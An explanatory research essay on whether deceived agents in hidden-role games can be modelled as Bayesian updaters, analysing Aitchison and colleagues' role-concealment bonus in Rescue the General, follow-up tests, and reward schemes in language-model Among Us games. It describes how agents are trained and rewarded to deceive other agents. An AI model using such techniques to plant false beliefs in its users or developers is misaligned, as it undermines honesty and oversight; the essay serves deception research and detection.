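# Modelling heuristic belief updates as Bayesian in multi-agent deception research, and when the approximation is justified

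## Deception, beliefs and Bayes' rule

In research on human and artificial agents, deception is behaviour that leads another agent to believe something false. Researchers study it in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where one or more players secretly work against the rest, and in safety research, which is concerned with AI systems that mislead their developers. Much of this work needs a model of how the deceived agent updates its beliefs. A common choice is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much an observation should change a belief. But the deceived agent is usually a trained neural network, a language model or a person, and there is little reason to think that any of these updates its beliefs by applying the theorem. The Bayesian model is then an approximation, and its accuracy can vary.

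The *deceiver* is an agent that acts or speaks in order to give another agent, the *target*, a false belief. The *modeller* is whoever describes how the target's beliefs change, either a researcher or a deceiver that has a model of the target. An *update rule* is any mapping, Bayesian or not, from an old belief and a new observation to a new belief.

A deceiver needs a model of the target in order to plan. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a poker player who bluffs because of how the bet will change an opponent's estimate of the hand. They contrast this with a stick insect, whose body misleads predators whatever the insect does, and with a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, possibly with no idea of what its owner thinks. Some researchers build a model of the target into an artificial deceiver.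 Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) did this in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* by rewarding agents on the assumption that the other players were Bayesian. Researchers also need a model of the target to predict which deceptions will work, and an evaluator deciding whether an act caused a false belief needs one to estimate what the target would have believed without the act.

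### A working definition of deception

The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. This is a better working definition than the dictionary's, to cause someone to believe what is false, which is too broad. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the dictionary definition also covers a white object that looks red in a certain light and an honest speaker who is mistaken. Under Carson's definition, the deceiver need not think the belief is false. If Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. Deception also requires success, so a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive.

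A true statement can also deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim, who distrusts him, that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim concludes, as Pavel expected, that Pavel is going to Minsk. The same sentence would have informed a trusting listener. Whether a sentence deceives depends on the target's update rule, so a wrong model of that rule can spoil a study of deception.

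Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turned Carson's definition into conditions on behaviour. The deceiver must intend to bring about the target's decision, and the target must believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. "Believe" here means "accept", so an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out the practical advantage that an experimenter can test for such a belief by changing the inputs and watching whether the behaviour changes.

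Ward and colleagues' main example shows the limits of the idea. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It either defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack, which benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. In one equilibrium the signaller always defends and the target never attacks. Ward and colleagues count the target as deceived whenever the signaller is weak. But a signal that never varies carries no information, so a Bayesian target correctly assigns a probability of 0.9 to the signaller being strong, both before and after the signal. The "false belief" comes from reducing that probability to a yes-or-no belief. Ward and colleagues say that a continuous measure might be more precise.

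The continuous measure is better suited to a comparison with Bayes' rule. *Lying, risk and accuracy* (Krauss, 2017) describes the harm of a lie as a loss of accuracy in the listener's degree of belief, where accuracy is closeness to the truth under some scoring rule. It also cites Staffel and Fallis for the view that a rise in confidence in a falsehood is enough for deception, even if the listener never believes it outright.

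Other definitions leave out the deceiver's intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) requires only that a system's signals lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. This is useful when the system's goals are unknown, but it still requires an account of the receiver's beliefs. *Formalizing Deception* goes further and calls an observation deceptive if an all-knowing ally of the target would prefer that the target had not seen it. Under that definition, an innocent suspect who truthfully admits to being the last person seen with the victim may count as a source of deception. The definition therefore seems too broad, at least when the question is what the deceiver did.

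### What a belief is in a network, a language model and a person

Beliefs are easiest to study in a network that has an output trained to report them. A *role predictor* is an output trained to give the probability that another agent has a particular hidden role, and a modeller can read this probability at every step of a game. The part of the network that chooses actions may or may not use it.

Without such an output, the modeller has to look for the agent's beliefs in its internal activations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. A hidden Markov model moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. For data from such a model, the Bayesian probabilities of the unseen states meet this definition. *Transformers Represent Belief State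 Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a linear map recovers those probabilities from the activations of transformers.

Decoding a Bayesian belief from a network's activations shows that the information is available in the network, but further tests are needed to show whether the network learned it or uses it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes and recovered the Bayesian beliefs from their activations with an R² of 0.93 when the symbols made the state easy to infer and 0.78 when they revealed little about it. The same procedure worked about as well on an untrained transformer with the same architecture.

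A language model can also report a probability directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a model as having a belief when its answers stay consistent across related questions, and larger models pass that check more often. The best evidence so far comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains, one drawn from transcripts of Werewolf games, and asked for probabilities, votes and bets in 16 questions about each case. Then they tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and for the best of them, the answer to one plain request for a probability had more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models' answers shifted with the framing, and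 these models often acted only at higher confidence when the action was a bet.

These were one-off decisions about fixed cases, so they support describing a belief at one moment but give less evidence about how it changes. There is also some doubt about whose belief it is. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in its reported probabilities came from which line of reasoning it happened to produce. Smith and colleagues add that a change of context may alter a model's belief or just start a role-play, and that the two are hard to tell apart.

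A modeller must infer people's beliefs from their reports and actions, and neither measures those beliefs precisely. Turning a vague belief into a number is imprecise, and how the question is asked affects the answer.

### Bayes' rule and an accusation

Suppose that player X is a wolf with probability 0.30. Another player speaks and may accuse X. Whatever X's role, 70% of speakers are honest and 30% are liars. The listener knows these shares but not whether this speaker is honest. Honest speakers make mistakes, and liars mostly accuse the innocent.

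| | X is a wolf | X is not a wolf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An honest speaker accuses X | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A liar accuses X | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A speaker of unknown type accuses X | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| A speaker of unknown type does not | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The third row is the average of the first two, weighted by the shares of honest speakers and liars: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. These numbers are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis H and an observation e, Bayes' rule is

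P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e).

After an accusation, the probability that X is a wolf is therefore 0.52 × 0.30 / (0.52 × 0.30 + 0.32 × 0.70) = 0.156 / 0.380, or 0.41. If the speaker does not accuse X, the probability is 0.144 / 0.620, or 0.23. A listener that updates this way is a *correct Bayesian*, meaning that it applies Bayes' rule with the true prior (the belief before the observation) and the true likelihoods. The accusation also raises the listener's probability that the speaker is a liar from 0.30 to 0.36.

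The rule is simpler in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. There it is an addition:

new log odds = old log odds + log [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)].

In natural logarithms, the listener's prior log odds are ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. The accusation adds ln(0.52/0.32) = 0.49, giving −0.36, which converts back to a probability of 0.41. Silence would instead add −0.35. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. The accusation provides 0.7 bits. It is weak evidence because the speaker may be lying: an accusation multiplies the odds by only 1.6 when the speaker's type is unknown, compared with 3.5 when the speaker is known to be honest.

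### Two things that hold for a correct Bayesian

The listener ends at 0.41 with probability 0.38 and at 0.23 with probability 0.62. The average is 0.156 + 0.144 = 0.30, exactly where it began. This is the *martingale property*: the average of a correct Bayesian's possible next beliefs equals its present belief. The proof takes one line. Multiply each possible new belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it, and add up:

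Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H).

In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) explain why a listener should expect their belief to stay the same on average. Thinking about what one might observe adds no information, so a listener who expects to become more suspicious on average should already be more suspicious. A belief can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. In one of their examples, a belief of 0.84 has a 0.80 probability of rising to 0.90 and a 0.20 probability of falling to 0.60, which leaves the expected belief at 0.84.

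The average is over all speakers, so it need not hold for a deceiver. A liar who accuses an innocent X moves the listener from 0.30 to 0.41 every time. The property also does not distinguish good updating from bad, since a listener that ignores everything and stays at 0.30 has it too. Metodiev and colleagues prove a uniqueness result, but they acknowledge that one of its assumptions already contains Bayes' rule.

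The second result concerns accuracy. The log score of a belief is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true: zero for certainty in the truth, and lower for anything else. Before anyone speaks, the listener's expected log score is 0.30 ln 0.30 + 0.70 ln 0.70 = −0.611. After hearing the speaker it is −0.593 on average. The expected gain, summed over both roles and both things the speaker can do, is

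Σ P(H and e) × ln [P(H | e) / P(H)].

This quantity is the mutual information between X's role and the speaker's behaviour. For each observation, the sum over roles is the relative entropy between the new belief and the old one, which is never negative, so the expected score of a correct Bayesian cannot fall below that of its prior. The two are equal only if the observation carries no information about X's role. In the example, the gain is 0.018. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove a related result, that a Bayesian's expected squared movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), where p is the belief. In the example, both equal 0.0075.

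A correct Bayesian can still be deceived. The listener's average gain of 0.018 combines an average gain of 0.071 from honest speakers with an average loss of 0.106 from liars. It gains overall because honest speakers are common enough and it knows how common they are. If liars made up more than about 40% of speakers while the listener still assumed 30%, it would do better to ignore all speakers.

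### Heuristic and learned updating

Real listeners use shortcuts. One is to trust every speaker, which overshoots the Bayesian posterior of 0.41 after one accusation. Another is to count accusations. For example, a listener might add 0.10 to its belief that X is a wolf for each accusation and ignore silence. After one speaker, its average belief is 0.338, above the prior of 0.30, so it breaks the martingale property, but its expected log score of −0.601 is still better than the prior's. The error grows as more speakers are heard. After ten, the listener's average belief is near 0.68, although X is a wolf only 30% of the time. Seven accusations make it certain, whereas a correct Bayesian would reach 0.93 after hearing seven independent speakers all accuse X.

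A third shortcut is to remember only the first and last events. Suppose ten independent speakers take turns and only the first and the tenth accuse X. The correct Bayesian also counts the eight silences and ends at 0.07. A listener that applies Bayes' rule only to the two events it remembers ends at 0.53. If the two accusations come in the middle instead, this listener remembers only silences and ends less suspicious than it started. The Bayesian's answer stays the same, because a sum of log likelihood ratios doesn't depend on the order of the events.

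Augenblick and Rabin classify human departures from Bayes' rule by whether people put too little or too much weight on the prior or on the new signal. In data from over three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events, they found that beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell, whereas for a Bayesian the two would be equal on average. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* argues that as people sort themselves by ideology, their opinions often drift in a predictable direction, which the martingale property of Bayesian beliefs forbids.

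When updating is learned, a recurrent network revises a list of numbers by applying the same function at each new observation, while a transformer processes the whole history at once. Training adjusts the weights of either network to reduce its errors, and neither contains a step that multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes what a small transformer does instead. Bayes' rule builds each new belief from the last one, but the attention layer processes all positions in parallel. It starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, as if that symbol were the only one. For a fixed fact such as X's role, this kind of sum gives 0.52 after two accusations, close to the Bayesian 0.53, but 1.07 after seven, which is too high to be a probability.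 The method is similar to counting accusations, except that silence counts too. In the trained transformers, the next layer corrected most of the distortion, and the final activations closely matched the Bayesian beliefs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) also reports transformers that reproduce exact Bayesian answers on controlled tasks. A modeller therefore has to compare the network's beliefs with the Bayesian ones, and cannot reject the Bayesian description just because the network never computes Bayes' rule.

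## A hidden-role game that assumed Bayesian targets

Aitchison and colleagues rewarded a deceiver on the assumption that the other players were Bayesian. They concede in a footnote that these players are not Bayesian, but call the assumption effective. Their method relies much less on the assumption than it first appears to, and their results are weak evidence about whether the other players were close to Bayesian.

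The game is Rescue the General. Four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to kill the general first, and one green player has a third role. The blue players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) uses the game again and describes a map of 32 by 32 squares, on which each player sees only its surroundings. Players have ten actions, including moving, shooting and interacting with the general. The evidence about a player's role therefore lies mainly in its actions, and the red player has a reason to hide its role.

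The players learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn a higher score. Each player also had a role predictor that learned from the true roles. Aitchison and colleagues compared two groups of four training runs. In one, red learned from the game's score alone, while in the other it also received a bonus at each step for hiding its role. This bonus relies on the Bayesian assumption.

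### From an action to a bonus

The bonus depends on how much an action changes the target's belief that the deceiver is red. To calculate this from the action alone, the deceiver needs three assumptions:

- The target updates by Bayes' rule.
- The target knows how likely a player of each role is to take each action.
- The deceiver can estimate what the target thinks the deceiver has seen.

The last of these matters because a player's choices depend on its observations. A blue player learns a lot from another player walking away from the general if it thinks that player has just seen the general, and very little if it thinks that player hasn't.

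Let P(z) be the target's present belief that the deceiver has role z, and let π_z(a) be the probability that a player with role z takes action a, given what the target thinks that player has seen. Bayes' rule gives the target's new belief in red:

P(red | a) = π_red(a) × P(red) / Σ π_z(a) P(z),

where the sum runs over the three roles. Dividing both sides by the old belief gives the factor by which the belief grows:

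ρ = P(red | a) / P(red) = π_red(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z).

The bonus is −log ρ, which equals log P(red) − log P(red | a). It is positive when a red player is less likely to take the action than the average player, where the average is weighted by the target's beliefs. The deceiver can therefore earn the bonus even if the target never settles on a false role.

Suppose the target assigns probability 0.2 to red, 0.2 to green and 0.6 to blue. A "red-looking" action has a probability of 0.30 if the player is red and 0.05 if the player is green or blue. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.10, so ρ = 0.30/0.10 = 3 and the bonus, in natural logarithms, is −1.10. The target's belief in red triples to 0.60. A "green-looking" action has a probability of 0.30 if the player is green and 0.05 otherwise. The denominator is again 0.10, so ρ = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 and the bonus is +0.69. The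 target's belief in red halves to 0.10.

As a side effect of the logarithm, a red player that has already given itself away loses almost nothing more by behaving like red. A belief can't rise above 1, so the worst possible bonus is log P(red), which is −1.61 at a belief of 0.2 but only −0.11 at 0.9.

The bonus also favours blending in over active misdirection. If the target's probabilities for red's actions match what red really does, red's average bonus is

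Σ π_red(a) × (−log ρ) = −Σ π_red(a) log [π_red(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z)].

The right-hand side is the negative of a relative entropy, so it is never positive. In the example, we can group everything else a player might do into a third action, with probabilities of 0.65 for red, 0.65 for green and 0.90 for blue. This third action earns red +0.21, so red's average is 0.30 × (−1.10) + 0.05 × 0.69 + 0.65 × 0.21 = −0.16. Red's best possible average is zero, which it gets by behaving so much like the other players that its actions carry no information.

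Red can average a bonus above zero only if the target's model of red is wrong. If red suddenly starts acting exactly like green while the target still expects the old behaviour, the average bonus is +0.29, and it stays positive until the target learns the new behaviour. So a deceiver cannot, on average, make a correct Bayesian less confident of the truth about its role. It can succeed by luck on a particular occasion, or on average against a target with outdated likelihoods.

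### How little depends on Bayes' rule

The formula for ρ contains the target's present belief. Aitchison and colleagues trained the deceiver's network to predict the outputs of the target's role predictor, using the actual outputs as training data, so the deceiver learns what the target believes however the target handles evidence. Bayes' rule supplies only the change caused by the next action, and one step later the deceiver makes a new estimate of the belief. This is safer than starting from the prior and applying Bayes' rule to everything that has happened since, because an error in the modelled update need not build up.

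The size of that one-step change can also be badly wrong without affecting which action looks better. For example, a target may under-react, moving its log odds of red against not red by only a fraction β of the Bayesian distance. With β = 0.5, the red-looking action multiplies the odds by √6, or about 2.4, instead of 6.

| | Red-looking action | Green-looking action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ for a Bayesian target | 3 | 0.5 |
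| Belief in red afterwards, Bayesian target | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Bonus from the formula | −1.10 | +0.69 |
| Belief in red afterwards, target with β = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Bonus from that target's real change in belief | −0.64 | +0.34 |

The green-looking action is still the better one, as it is for any target whose belief always moves more when a Bayesian's would, however small the movement. If red cared only about hiding its role and faced one such target, a bonus based on Bayes' rule would favour the same action at each step as a bonus based on how the target actually updates.

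But red also wants to win. The bonuses for the two actions differ by 1.79 under the formula, but by only 0.98 under the under-reacting target's beliefs. If the red-looking action earned 1.4 more points in the game, and points and bonus had equal weight, red should take it against this target, but the formula would lead red to choose the green-looking one. Giving the bonus less weight would correct most of this error if every target under-reacted to the same degree.

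With several targets, the formula can even rank red's options in the wrong order. Suppose that, under Bayesian updating, red could either halve one blue player's belief (ρ = 0.5) or reduce another's from 0.20 to 0.12 (ρ = 0.6). The formula gives +0.69 and +0.51, so it ranks the first option higher. But if the first player has β = 0.5 and the second is fully Bayesian, the real values are +0.34 and +0.51, and red should choose the second option.

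Errors can also add up in the bonus even though they don't in the belief. Suppose red takes the red-looking action twice. A Bayesian target goes from 0.20 to 0.60 to 0.90, and the two bonuses, −1.10 and −0.41, sum to −1.50, the total fall in −log P(red). For a Bayesian target, the bonuses always sum to the total change because each step starts where the last one ended. The target with β = 0.5 goes from 0.20 to 0.38 to 0.60. The deceiver knows that the belief is 0.38 after the first action, so it calculates the second bonus from a Bayesian update starting there. That bonus is −0.73, which brings the total to −1.83, but the actual change is only −1.10. Red would receive a larger penalty with the slow target than with the Bayesian one, although the slow target ends up less suspicious.

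The extreme case is a target that never updates. Its belief stays at 0.20, so red gains another +0.69 for every green-looking action, with no limit on the total, even though the target never becomes more deceived. Red's estimate of the belief would be perfectly accurate throughout.

### Five things a Bayesian model may have to get right

Whether Bayes' rule models a target well enough therefore depends on what the modeller wants from it. The possible demands can be ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to meet.

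1. *The direction of the update.* The model has to predict whether an action will make the target more or less suspicious. This is enough to sort actions into revealing and concealing ones. Any target with β above zero meets the demand, and a target that ignores the evidence does not.
2. *The ranking of actions.* The model has to predict which of several actions will leave the target least suspicious. A deceiver that cares only about concealment needs no more than this. A target with a constant β meets the demand, but a group of targets with different values of β may not.
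3. *The size of the update.* This matters when the deceiver weighs concealment against other goals, or when the target acts only above some level of belief. If a blue player shoots when its belief in red passes 0.5, then a Bayesian target shoots after one red-looking action, at 0.60, and the target with β = 0.5 does not, at 0.38.
4. *The result of a long sequence.* A deceiver that plans ahead has to predict beliefs it has not yet observed, and so does a researcher who can't read the target's beliefs at all. Here each modelled belief is the starting point for the next one. After one, two and three red-looking actions, the Bayesian model predicts 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98, and the target with β = 0.5 is really at 0.38, 0.60 and 0.79. The gap in log odds grows by 0.90 with each action. The gap in probability grows and then shrinks again, because both beliefs approach 1.
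5. *The target's expectations about its own future beliefs.* A blue player that must choose between following a suspect and searching for the general has to judge how much it would learn by following. A correct Bayesian can work this out from its likelihoods. Another target might update perfectly whenever evidence arrives and still never go looking for any, because it treats its present belief as final. A modeller that watched only its updates would find no error.

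For the bonus in Rescue the General to work, the model mainly has to rank actions correctly. It also has to get the bonus's size about right, since red also plays for points. It doesn't have to get a long sequence of beliefs right, or the target's expectations about itself. This may be why Aitchison and colleagues could call the Bayesian assumption effective while knowing it to be false. A red player that did well with this bonus would show that the formula had ranked actions usefully, but not that targets are Bayesian, because a target with β = 0.5 would have produced nearly the same ranking.

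### What the experiment found

Players put an average probability of 0.617 ± 0.08 on the true roles against deceptive opponents, compared with 0.707 ± 0.07 against ordinary opponents. Red's score was −7.21 with the bonus and −8.71 without it. Both differences are in the direction Aitchison and colleagues predicted.

The evidence is weak, however. Each group had only four runs, and the intervals for the two probabilities (0.537 to 0.697 and 0.637 to 0.777) overlap. The difference of 0.09 is smaller than the combined uncertainty of about 0.11. The bonus probably did make red harder to identify, since this is what it rewards, but eight runs are too few to confirm it.

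Aitchison and colleagues say that blue players facing deceptive opponents did worse than they would have by guessing from the number of players in each role, and put the value of that guess at 0.659. If this were right, and blue teams reliably scored below that guess, they could not consist of correct Bayesians. Guessing from the counts is the prior, and a correct Bayesian's expected log score can't fall below that of its prior.

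The figure of 0.659 is hard to reproduce as a guess about all three roles. A blue player knows its own role and faces five others: one red, one green and three blue. Guessing from the counts, it gives each of them a probability of 0.2 of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. It therefore puts 0.2 on the truth for the red player, 0.2 for the green player and 0.6 for each of the three blue ones. The geometric mean is the natural average here, because its logarithm is the average log score. With the player's own role included at a probability of 1, it is

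(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6³)^(1/6) = 0.453.

Leaving out the player's own role lowers it to 0.387. An arithmetic mean doesn't help either, giving 0.533 with the player's own role and 0.44 without it.

A different calculation does give 0.659. Suppose that the blue player only has to say whether each of the others is red. It then puts 0.2 on the truth for the red player and 0.8 for each of the other four, and

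(0.2 × 0.8⁴)^(1/6) = 0.659.

Aitchison and colleagues give no derivation, but the agreement to three digits suggests that they calculated the guess this way. If they measured the players' beliefs over all three roles, they compared a three-way score with a two-way guess. The right comparison is then 0.453, and the blue players beat it even against deceptive opponents, since the whole interval lies above it. If they measured beliefs about red alone, 0.659 is the right comparison, but it lies well inside the interval. The results don't show in either case that the blue players did worse than the guess.

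So the experiment provides no evidence that the targets broke this rule for correct Bayesians. It doesn't show that they were close to Bayesian either, because many poor update rules also beat the prior. For example, the listener who added 0.10 for every accusation beat it after one speaker. Even if the targets had reliably scored below the prior, that would not by itself have shown that they weren't Bayesian, since Bayesian players with outdated likelihoods can also score below it.

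Red's better score is weaker evidence of deception than the change in beliefs, because red can improve its score in other ways. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had 21 language models play more than 8,700 games based on Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crewmates and the survivors meet to vote someone out. The players were asked for their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting. A model's rating as a crewmate, calculated from wins, correlated at 0.81 with its skill at detecting impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with how well it deceived, and at 0.47 with how well it survived. When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 scored below zero on the measure of deception, yet some won much more often as impostors than others, so a study that recorded only wins would not have ranked them by how well they deceived.

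### Later tests of the bonus

Sane and colleagues used the same bonus as a baseline for their own method. They tested the bonus in Rescue the General, a coin-collecting game, and a five-player version of Avalon in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. The deceiver did worse with the bonus than without it in all three games. The last column below gives the difference, with a standard error calculated as if the runs were independent.

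| Game and measure | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue the General, red's win rate | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −0.054 ± 0.043 |
| Avalon, spies' win rate | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | −0.100 ± 0.103 |
| Coin game, deceiver's return | −4.960 ± 0.147 | −5.307 ± 0.285 | −0.347 ± 0.321 |

None of these differences is much larger than its standard error. In Avalon, the three runs with the bonus had win rates of 0.44, 0.15 and 0.14, so the best of them had a higher win rate than any run without it. Three results in the same direction are still mild evidence that the bonus doesn't help a deceiver win. They don't flatly contradict the earlier experiment, because it reported red's score, not its win rate. In Rescue the General, red's win rate also fell late in training under every method, so the final figures compare players that were nearly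 all losing.

Sane and colleagues attribute the poor results to the bonus making the deceiver so artificially cautious that observers notice. This is possible, but they base the comparison on win rates and returns, which can't show whether anyone noticed. The form of the bonus suggests a simpler explanation. Against a target whose beliefs about red are up to date, the bonus is at best zero on average, and red gets closest to zero by acting like everyone else, which means not killing the general.

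Their own method drops the fixed bonus for concealment. It learns how valuable each state of the observers' beliefs is to the deceiver, then shifts the deceiver's behaviour towards actions that should lead to valuable beliefs k steps later. Those beliefs may be false or true, depending on the game. To predict them, the method applies Bayes' rule k times without checking the observers again in between, so the fourth demand on the list applies to it as well as the second and third.

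Sane and colleagues prove that if ε is the largest error in the log likelihoods at any step, the total absolute error in the predicted belief after k steps is at most 2kε. But ε covers only mistakes about what the observer sees. The proof assumes that the observer updates exactly by Bayes' rule, so the limit doesn't cover an observer that under-reacts, even though Sane and colleagues say elsewhere that the opponent "need not literally execute Bayes' rule".

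In Rescue the General, their method's win rate was 0.185 ± 0.073 when it looked one step ahead, 0.205 ± 0.138 with three steps and 0.066 ± 0.016 with five. They attribute the fall at five steps to accumulating errors. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the uncertainty is large, and in Avalon going from three steps to five made almost no difference (0.423 and 0.413). The clearest improvement came in Avalon, where replacing the deceiver's own view with a learned estimate of each observer's view raised the one-step win rate from 0.363 ± 0.110 to 0.557 ± 0.048, compared with 0.343 for ordinary training. Both versions use Bayes' rule, so the gain came from the likelihoods fed into it.

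Sane and colleagues also departed from Bayes' rule in some runs because training became unstable when the modelled belief came too close to certainty. They sometimes divided the log likelihoods by a number τ greater than 1. This shrinks every log likelihood ratio between two roles by the same factor, so the modelled observer under-reacts with β = 1/τ. They also sometimes mixed the new belief with a uniform one, so that the modelled observer never became certain. Both changes could help match real observers, although that was not their purpose. For example, a modeller could choose τ to fit the target's measured updates.

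According to a case study in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Aitchison and colleagues' bonus depends on opponents who update over roles by Bayes' rule, and has almost no validity outside games of this kind. The conclusion is reasonable, but Bayes' rule is probably not the main reason for it, since most of the ranking would stay the same if targets under-reacted. The bonus also requires a short, fixed list of roles and a known probability for every action under each role, which is harder to satisfy outside a game because nobody has these probabilities for, say, honest and dishonest salespeople.

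### The missing comparison

Neither Aitchison and colleagues nor Sane and colleagues compare the calculated bonus with the real change in the target's belief. That comparison would test the Bayesian assumption directly. At each step, the modeller would record the output of the target's role predictor before and after red's action and calculate log P(red) − log P(red | a) without using Bayes' rule. The modeller would then train a second red player on this measured bonus and compare it with the one trained on −log ρ. Aitchison and colleagues already used the targets' role predictions as training data, and their code is public, so they had most of what the experiment would need.

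*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on measured beliefs is practical. Its game is also based on Among Us, with one impostor and four crewmates, all played by a small language model. Before the discussion and after every message, the game prompts each living crewmate to say whom it would vote out. B is the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates give to the real impostor. After each message, the speaker's reward is the change in B if it is a crewmate, and the negative of that change if it is the impostor. If a message from the impostor lowers one crewmate's probability from 0.20 to 0.14 and leaves the others unchanged, the impostor earns 0.06, whatever update rule that crewmate follows.

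Measuring beliefs has an advantage when targets are credulous in ways that a modeller did not foresee. Sarkar and colleagues observed that impostors learned to accuse other players in return, and that crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to support what others claimed. A deceiver trained on measured beliefs is rewarded for exploiting such a habit as soon as doing so works, whereas one trained on −log ρ is rewarded only if the likelihoods already include the habit. However, the experiment does not show how much the measured reward contributed to deception, because Sarkar and colleagues tested its contribution only for the crewmates. Adding it to a crewmate model that had already learned to identify impostors improved the win rate by a fairly small amount.

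Belief changes are harder to attribute when the idea is applied to Rescue the General. In Sarkar and colleagues' discussions, only one message separates two surveys of the crewmates' beliefs, so the message is the obvious cause of any change. In Rescue the General, six players act throughout, so a blue player's belief about red may change because of something green did. The formula for ρ avoids this problem by considering only red's action, but a bonus based on measured belief changes would include the effects of everyone else's actions as noise. Averaging over many steps would remove much of that noise. A cleaner method would be to run the target's role predictor twice on the same moment of the game, once with red's real action and once with an action drawn at random according to the target's beliefs about red's role, and take the difference in log belief.

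Cruder versions of the bonus would help show which of the five demands matters. One could replace −log ρ with +1 when ρ is below 1 and −1 when it is above. If red did just as well with it, Bayes' rule would have contributed only the direction of the update. Another could halve the modelled movement in log odds, as for a target with β = 0.5. If red did equally well with the full movement, the half movement and the measured one, the choice between Bayesian and slower targets would make no practical difference in this game, and the word "effective" in the footnote would be justified. If the measured bonus did clearly better, the next question would be whether the targets under-react, differ from one another or respond to something the likelihoods leave out.

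## Check that some Bayesian could hold these beliefs

A target whose beliefs differ from the correct Bayesian ones may be following another update rule, or it may be a *misspecified Bayesian*, which applies Bayes' rule to a wrong idea of how its evidence arises. The formula for the bonus in Rescue the General is still right for a misspecified Bayesian once the modeller replaces the true likelihoods with the target's own, but the formula itself may be wrong for a target that follows another rule.

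A modeller usually can't look inside the target to see how it updates its beliefs, but can check whether it is an *as-if Bayesian*, meaning that its beliefs match those of some Bayesian, however the target forms them. Most update rules pass this check for a single update, but far fewer pass it for a sequence of updates.

### Working backwards from beliefs to likelihoods

Suppose the listener in the accusation example forgets that liars exist and applies the likelihoods of honest speakers to everyone. This credulous listener is a misspecified Bayesian by construction. An accusation moves its belief that X is a wolf from 0.30 to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.60, and silence moves it to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.56) = 0.14. A correct Bayesian would have ended at 0.41 after an accusation and 0.23 after silence.

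A modeller who saw only the three beliefs, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.14, could reconstruct the mistake. Let m be the probability that the listener itself gives to hearing an accusation. Any Bayesian, however mistaken, expects its belief to stay the same on average according to its own model, so

0.60 m + 0.14 (1 − m) = 0.30,

which gives m = 0.35. Bayes' rule, rearranged, then gives the likelihoods. The listener must think that an accusation has probability 0.35 × 0.60 / 0.30 = 0.7 if X is a wolf and 0.35 × 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.2 if X is not. These are the figures for honest speakers.

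Accusations actually occur with probability 0.38, so the listener's average belief after one speaker is 0.314 rather than 0.30. Testing the martingale property on enough real data would therefore show that this listener is not a correct Bayesian, but it would not show that the listener is non-Bayesian.

The reconstruction works whenever the prior lies strictly between the two possible new beliefs, because only then is m strictly between 0 and 1. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) proves more generally that an update rule matches some misspecified Bayesian at a given prior if and only if the prior lies in the relative interior of the convex hull of the possible new beliefs. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those beliefs, and the relative interior leaves out its edges. With two roles, the hull is the interval from the lowest possible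 new belief to the highest.

The condition is necessary because a Bayesian's prior is always the average of its possible new beliefs, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to the signals. It is sufficient because any suitable set of weights can serve as those probabilities, and rearranging Bayes' rule then gives the likelihoods.

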